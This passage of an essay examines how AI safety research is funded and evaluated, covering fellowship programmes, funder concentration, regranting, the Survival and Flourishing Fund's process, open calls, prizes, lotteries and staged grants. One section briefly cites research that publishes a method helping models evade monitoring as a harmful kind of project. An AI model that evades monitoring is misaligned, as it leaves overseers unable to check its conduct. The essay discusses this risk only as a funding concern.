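Advertising explains some of this. Shimi reached people who already read the same websites, and students elsewhere may rule themselves out because careers advice tends to list existing agendas that require maths or programming. But PIBBSS deliberately recruited more widely and still had trouble. Its experience with machine-learning projects suggests another reason. It seems that physicists can work with interpretability researchers using equations, which both understand, while a political theorist may have to spend most of a summer agreeing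 with them on what a problem is.

Career incentives make this worse. Academics need publications that colleagues in their discipline respect, and a forum post about AI won't count for much with a law school's hiring committee. PIBBSS responded to such conflicts by selecting participants more carefully, which probably improved its output but made it harder for people with secure careers elsewhere to take part. Its postdoctoral positions with the Fields Institute are a better solution because researchers can spend two years on the work and keep an academic job title, though so far these positions are for mathematical research.

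### How far the results can be trusted

Refine's founder, Shimi, judged his programme a failure and the organisers of PIBBSS judged theirs a success, but they used different measures. Shimi counted people with a radically different agenda of their own. The PIBBSS organisers counted people who had made interesting progress, which someone can do while helping with a mentor's agenda. By that easier standard, Refine would probably have scored above zero.

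In its announcements for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and its website has since given 75% for those who took part before 2026. These are good figures for a programme that prepares people for existing jobs, but they are little help in judging whether it produces new approaches, since an alumnus who joins a company's evaluation team counts the same as one who starts a new field. They also don't show how many of these people would have found such jobs anyway, and MATS can pick people who were likely to succeed because it has well over a thousand applicants.

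These programmes are rarely evaluated independently. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that, of the programmes it compared, only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the least favourable estimate. AI Safety Camp spends $60,000 to $300,000 a year. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, claims that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term or say how it got the figure.

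MATS could test its effect much better by drawing lots among applicants near the cut-off and following both groups for a few years, since the groups would differ only by chance. Suppose the programme raised the share of people working in AI safety two years later from 40% to 60%. A trial with about 95 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Mentors ranked 189 people for summer 2026, and 63 of them went on a waiting list, so MATS could reach that number by combining several cohorts.

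The same method would not work for Refine's original aim. If 2% of people start a new research agenda without a programme and 4% do so with one, the trial would need more than 1,100 people in each group. PIBBSS has had fewer than a hundred fellows since it began. Yet doubling the rate of new agendas could be well worth the money, because one good agenda can occupy many researchers for years.

Programmes that hope for rare successes therefore have to be judged partly by examining those successes. An outsider would need to read the work several years later, find out where the idea came from, and ask what the person would have done without the fellowship. Refine's outside readers were a step towards this. They could now look again at the five participants' work, and at Shai's, and decide which of it opened up a problem that others have since found worth pursuing.

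## Funding rules that could support dissenting research

People can now see which Refine and PIBBSS fellows had ideas that proved fruitful. Funders have to choose before there are any results, and they usually have to explain the choice to a donor, a board or a colleague.

Suppose a programme officer has two proposals for $100,000 each. One team will run an existing honesty test on twenty language models and publish the results in six months. A philosopher wants to work out whether it makes sense to say that a neural network has a goal. If neither project produces an interesting finding, the officer can show the board twenty sets of results from the team but only a folder of notes from the philosopher. Turning the philosopher down carries almost no risk, because nobody will know what the philosopher would have written. The officer will therefore lean towards the honesty test even if both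 projects seem equally promising.

Ryan Kidd thought this sort of drift was already happening in 2024. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he wrote that the big funders of technical safety work had moved towards applied research and away from agent foundations and interpretability.

### Whether missing good work is now the bigger mistake

In 2026 some effective altruists argued that as budgets grow, rejecting good projects becomes a worse mistake than funding bad ones. Suppose a funder gets 100 applications for $100,000 each, and 20 of them are good. With $1 million, it can fund only 10, so every bad grant takes the place of a good one. With $8 million, it can fund 80, so a bad grant wastes money but needn't displace a good one.

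These writers wanted funders to back many small, varied experiments and learn from the results. They also wanted the experiments to reflect different views of AI as well as different topics. For example, someone who sees AI as a tool will look for ways to control it, while someone who thinks first about relationships may ask how to train a system that cares about people.

Total funding is growing. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, gives figures for thirteen funders, many of them estimates. They total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Much more may come from the AI companies' founders and staff.

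But the money has not reached everyone who applied for a small grant. In a 2026 round run by grantmaking.ai, a new project housed at Manifund, 581 applicants competed for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received about $30,000 each. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for Refine, made 100–200 grants a year until 2024. Its public database lists 20 in 2025 and 13 in 2026, and it closed in August 2026. Other programmes have replaced some of this funding. BlueDot Impact had made more than 1,200 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000.

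Good work was probably going unfunded in 2026, partly because potential funders didn't have enough money. In that funding round, 58 applicants received nothing even though reviewers understood their proposals well enough to endorse them.

Even if a project's success is independent of the others', a funder can't choose it only because it is different. Suppose a funder already backs a project with a 10% chance of success and can add one more. Adding an independent project with a 10% chance would raise the chance of at least one success to 19%. If the second project also had a 10% chance overall, but resembled the first so closely that it had a 50% chance of working when the first one worked, the total would be 15%. An independent project with a 1% chance would bring the total to only 10.9%, so the similar project would be a much better addition.

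Projects that look different can also fail together, for example because they rely on the same flawed test or because their funding depends on AI share prices, as TNW described. A crash in those prices could force a funder with a hundred unrelated projects to cut all of them in the same year.

### How concentrated the funding is

The table uses Manifund's figures, with the five smallest funders combined.

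| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Can a stranger apply? (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mostly through calls for particular kinds of project |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | No call open |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | By email, but most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | No |
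| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | No |
| Five others | about $17m | about $53m | Yes, at four of them |

Coefficient gave about 72% of the 2025 total and expected to give about 54% in 2026. The effective number of funders, calculated the same way as the effective number of agendas, rises from 1.9 to 3.0. Some of that rise may not be real, because Coefficient's $1 billion covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI, and the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate. By November, the foundation hadn't published a list of the AI grants it had described in June.

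The funders also overlap. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn funds both of the smaller organisations. Nate Soares and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and for Lightcone Commons in 2026. A researcher turned down by one funder may therefore encounter the same people at the next.

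Most of the funding is hard to get for someone with an odd idea and no contacts. The six funders that take general applications expected to give a combined $142 million or so in 2026, less than 8% of the total. Most of the rest goes to projects that funders' own staff have found. A curious grantmaker can discover unusual people this way, but people who already know somebody in the field are easier to find.

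The largest funders have different priorities. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million to start new organisations. This suits an entrepreneur better than a mathematician who wants a year to think, although one Coefficient team also takes general applications. The OpenAI Foundation concentrates on biological and cyber defences, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. Macroscopic funds work on two less mainstream subjects, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems.

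In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars suggests a useful test of concentration, which is whether anyone else could become an organisation's main funder if the current one withdrew. He thinks many of Coefficient's grantees could not find a replacement. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea, so a funder can narrow research without rejecting anything. Lewars sells advice to large donors and runs a small fund of his own, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

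### Regranting

A regrantor gets a budget and can spend it without asking a committee. A regrantor who understands the philosopher's question could pay for six months' work on it. In 2025, Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in total. For 2026, Manifund hoped to raise $5 million and give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each to start with, and 20 others $50,000 each.

Manifund's best evidence is a set of successes described in *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising post. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, which works on developmental interpretability. Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million. Manifund treats the early grant like a stake in a start-up and calculates that it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting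 altogether.

This shows that the regrantors spotted a project early that a much bigger funder later wanted to support. It can't show that the research made AI safer, and judging projects this way would count any that Coefficient never came to like as worthless, however good they were. Timaeus might also have survived without the regrantors, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $426,000 for it in the second half of the same year.

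The other successes raise a similar doubt. Four of the six that Manifund lists are technical projects on current models. Joseph Bloom used one regrant to release software for sparse autoencoders, the interpretability method that DeepMind's team later gave up on as a general solution. The regrant that looks most like support for a dissenter was also one of the smallest. Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, so that he could spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Claude Opus 4.

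Regranting seems to be a good way to fund people early. Whether it funds different ideas depends on who the regrantors are. Many of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at AI companies, where they learned a lot about current models. To fund more legal theory or political science, a platform would have to give budgets to people who can judge work in those fields.

Small budgets limit regrantors too. Kidd's $25,000 met only the minimum for the PIBBSS request and was about 2% of the $1.2 million needed for its most basic plan.

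### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund handles much larger sums, but a few enthusiastic evaluators can still be enough to get an applicant funded. Each evaluator, called a recommender, says how valuable the next dollar to each applicant would be and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more. The funder makes similar judgements about how much money each recommender should direct. A program then cycles through the recommenders, each time assigning some money to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their numbers before the final calculation, and the funder can make adjustments afterwards.

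Suppose three recommenders have $100,000 each to assign. They all give a solid project 6 points for its first dollar, and its value falls by one point for every $150,000 it receives. One of them gives a strange project 9 points for its first dollar, falling by one for every $25,000, and the other two give it 1 point. Those two put all their money into the solid project, which lowers its value to about 4.7 points. The third puts her whole $100,000 into the strange project, because it is still worth 5 points to her after she has spent it all.

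A committee that averaged the scores would instead give all $300,000 to the solid project. The strange project's average is about 3.7 points for its first dollar, while the solid project would still be worth 4 points after receiving the full amount.

PIBBSS is a real example of an organization that one group of recommenders favored far more than the others did. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders worked in three groups, the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. The three on the Freedom Track recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, the six on the Main Track recommended $12,000, and the three on the Fairness Track recommended nothing. The fund also calculates what an imaginary recommender with everyone's average views would recommend, which for PIBBSS was nothing.

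This wasn't unusual in 2025, when 30 of the 88 recommendations got all their money from one track. The averaged views accounted for only about 10% of the total. Each track had several members, so these figures can't show how often a grant depended on a single person.

The enthusiasts could secure PIBBSS's recommendation, but most of the money depended on outside donors. PIBBSS had chosen to receive $994,000 of it as a matching pledge, which would pay out only as other donors gave the same amount. Applicants who accepted such pledges got a boost in the calculation. PIBBSS had also once received $239,000 for a summer fellowship from the dominant funder, Coefficient, which was then called Open Philanthropy.

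The choice of recommenders matters as much as the arithmetic. In 2025 the Fairness Track's recommenders included Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who want AI safety to be a broader field. Its recommendations totaled $1.8 million, slightly less than the fund had expected, while the Freedom Track's totaled $14 million, more than three times the top of its expected range. A funder can include critics and still give most of the weight to other people's views.

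Convincing one person is also enough to get into the process. About 40 people called speculators each have $400,000–500,000 for quick grants, and a researcher who gets one is guaranteed consideration in the main round. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, over 95% of evaluated applications had received such a grant. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026 with a process modelled on this one, invites some people to make immediate grants and repays them out of the next round.

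The chief executive of the organisation that runs the 2026 round said the process had caused confusion and delays, angered some evaluators and left some recommended applications without support. The organisers had asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30–35 disputed proposals, and had wrongly suggested in earlier messages that this panel could veto grants. In October the fund withdrew a recommendation for John Wentworth, citing public statements he had made that it found contrary to its values. It didn't mention his research, and it had paid him an earlier grant. Donors still make the final decision on grants, whatever the recommenders advise.

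### Open calls across many fields

A funder who doesn't know where the good ideas are can advertise the problem and let people from any discipline apply. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, does this with grants typically of £50,000 to £1 million (UK government, *The Alignment Project*). Its priorities included cryptography, computational complexity theory and cognitive science (Research Connect, *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*).

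The AI Security Institute received more than 800 funding applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, which suggests that many researchers outside the usual circles would work on alignment if someone paid them. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

The selection process was less open than the invitation to apply. Assessors judged every submission on its relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team. The innovation criterion may help a newcomer with a strange idea, but it is hard to show that such an idea is feasible and actionable before anyone has tried it. Staff then helped the shortlisted applicants sharpen their plans and explain how their work would make a difference, which probably improved many proposals and made them more alike. This help came after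 the institute had rejected seven out of eight applicants, including any who couldn't explain themselves well on the first form.

An open call can bring in new disciplines and still leave the definition of the problem mostly fixed. A cryptographer with a new way to check an AI system's work may apply, but someone who thinks alignment is the wrong question has little reason to.

Some of the money also comes from the companies whose products the research is about. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. That doesn't mean OpenAI influenced which projects received grants. The institute announced the grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the research.

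### Letting one person or company make the bet

A funder can also hire someone with a strong view and fund research based on it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) does this with Safeguarded AI, a programme that pursues formal safety guarantees. Nora Ammann joined the programme after stepping down as leader of PIBBSS.

This rule suits an idea that needs several teams at once. Formal guarantees, for example, need a world model, a definition of harm and a proof checker, and a small grant would not pay for all three. A committee might fund the checker because it looks useful and reject the world model because it looks impossible, even though the checker can't be used without the model. One director can fund all the parts and make sure they fit together.

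But all the teams then depend on the director's main assumption, so the programme counts as only one approach, however many universities take part. Funding it can still be sensible if nobody else is pursuing that approach.

A company can do something similar with its own money. AE Studio looks for alignment ideas that other people have neglected, and a firm that does this needs only its owners' approval to try one. It can start quickly, but it can also drop the work just as fast when business is bad. Its staff also have to judge their own ideas, so outside readers matter more than they do for a project that a committee has already reviewed.

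### Prizes for finished work

A funder can avoid guessing about a proposal by paying for research after it is done. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people, funds both proposals and existing work. In its first round of grants, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. By the end of September 2026, it had also announced $75,000 in prizes for existing work.

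Prizes help a theorist whose plan sounded hopeless but whose theorem is correct. Because the money comes only after the proof, they favour people with savings or a university job. A researcher whose careful attempt fails gets nothing, even if knowing about the failure would save others a year of work. Prizes therefore work best alongside small grants that don't require much of a plan.

### Drawing lots

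In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove clearly bad proposals, and the funder then chooses among the rest at random. One objection is that random selection discards what reviewers know about the remaining proposals.

How much it loses depends on where the funder uses it. The 2026 round had 91 endorsed applicants and 33 grants. Suppose that ten of the 91 would do excellent work, five on familiar topics and five on unusual ones, and that the reviewers are good at recognising the familiar five. On average, their top 33 would include 3.5 of the familiar five but only one of the unusual five. Suppose also that their top 22 would include 3 of the familiar five and 0.5 of the unusual five.

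| How the funder picks 33 projects | Excellent and familiar | Excellent and unusual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 33 in the ranking | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Top 22, then 11 by lot from the rest | 3.3 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| All 33 by lot | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Awarding every grant by lottery would lose nearly one excellent project, while using a lottery only for the last third would lose none in this example, because I assumed that reviewers choose no better than chance near the cut-off. If they do choose better than chance there, the smaller lottery would also lose some excellent projects on average. A funder could test this with the kind of trial suggested above for MATS, since the lottery would already have divided the applicants at random.

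A partial lottery can't help applicants reviewers have already rejected. In the 2026 round, 490 applicants didn't get an endorsement, and a very unfamiliar idea is more likely to be among those than among the 91 who did. Reviewers would have to be lenient in the initial screening, perhaps checking only whether the applicant understands the problem and has a way to find out if the idea is wrong.

### Longer grants

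Wentworth's Alice failed because her funders wanted results within months. Many grants are still short. BlueDot's grants for new projects last 6–12 months, and a 2026 call for research on groups of AI systems, backed by Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others, offered one or two years of funding. In September 2026, Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million to a fund that backs people rather than specific projects and can support them for several years.

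In the made-up field described earlier, only 16% of the people who start on a hard problem would get a third year of funding. Three-year grants would give it to all of them.

If funders renewed the longer grants at the same rates, the field would still end up with 25% of its researchers on hard problems, but it would take about three times as long to get there. Longer grants change the final balance only if people use the extra time to produce something that funders recognise. If that raised the renewal rate for hard problems from 40% to 60%, the share of researchers working on them would settle at a third.

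Longer grants also mean that a funder can support fewer people. The money that supports one theorist for three years could instead support three theorists for a first year. If most of them are going to make no progress, the funder might prefer to find that out early.

### Preventing harm when there are more funders

Most failed research only wastes money, but some projects could make things worse, for example by publishing a method that helps models evade monitoring. The more funders there are, the more likely it is that one of them will approve such a project by mistake. Lewars considers this perhaps the most worrying objection to his own proposal.

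Suppose funders judge projects independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular harmful project and a 20% chance of recognizing the value of a particular good but strange one.

| Rule | Harmful project gets money | Strange good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 5% | 20% |
| Five funders, any one can approve | 23% | 67% |
| Fifteen funders, any one can approve | 54% | 96% |
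| Five funders, two must approve | 2% | 26% |

Lewars expects fewer than fifteen sizeable new funders and hopes they would share their assessments of projects. But if they shared assessments on everything, they might also talk one another out of good projects that seem strange. It would be better to judge separately whether a project will work and whether it could do harm. One enthusiast's judgment should be enough on whether it will work, but any sign of danger should prompt a second opinion, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel was meant to provide. A project with no such sign, such as a philosopher's study of the meaning of "goal", would not need a panel.

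### Weak ideas and the label of dissent

Most unpopular ideas are unpopular because they are bad. If a funder set aside a tenth of its budget for dissenters, many applicants would start calling themselves dissenters, and some would take every rejection as proof of their originality. New funders may not solve this either. Lewars admits that they may recruit from the same small group as the old ones, and that inexperienced grantmakers will probably choose worse at first.

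Paying in stages limits how much a funder spends on bad ideas. Suppose a funder gives $50,000 each to 100 ideas that nobody can judge in advance, two of which are good. After a year it reviews them all and gives another $500,000 to each one that looks promising. If the review passes 70% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, the funder spends about $8.2 million and fully funds 1.4 good ideas on average. If it had committed the full $550,000 to each idea upfront, the same money would have paid for about 15 ideas, of which only 0.3 would be good on average.

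The result depends heavily on how accurate the review is. Good theoretical work may have little to show after a year. If the review passed only 20% of the good ideas, the funder would end up with an average of 0.4 good agendas, hardly better than paying in full for ideas picked at random. Some advocates of wider funding recommend reviews after 6–12 months, but these could bring back the pressure those advocates want to remove.

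When making the grant, a funder can reduce this problem by agreeing with the researcher on the criteria for the later review. The applicant doesn't have to promise results to get the money, and neither side can change the criteria afterward. For the philosopher, the criteria might be two definitions of a goal and a case in which they give different answers about the same network. For a theorist like Alice, the criterion might be a proof that one approach to eliciting latent knowledge can't work. Both could meet their criteria without solving the main problem, and an outsider could check whether they had met them.

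The agreement should also specify what would count as failure. A researcher who can't name any result that would change their mind is asking the funder to take the work on faith. The funder has to be willing to stop paying a researcher it likes if the work fails on the agreed terms, and to keep paying one who has met them even if the work still looks strange.
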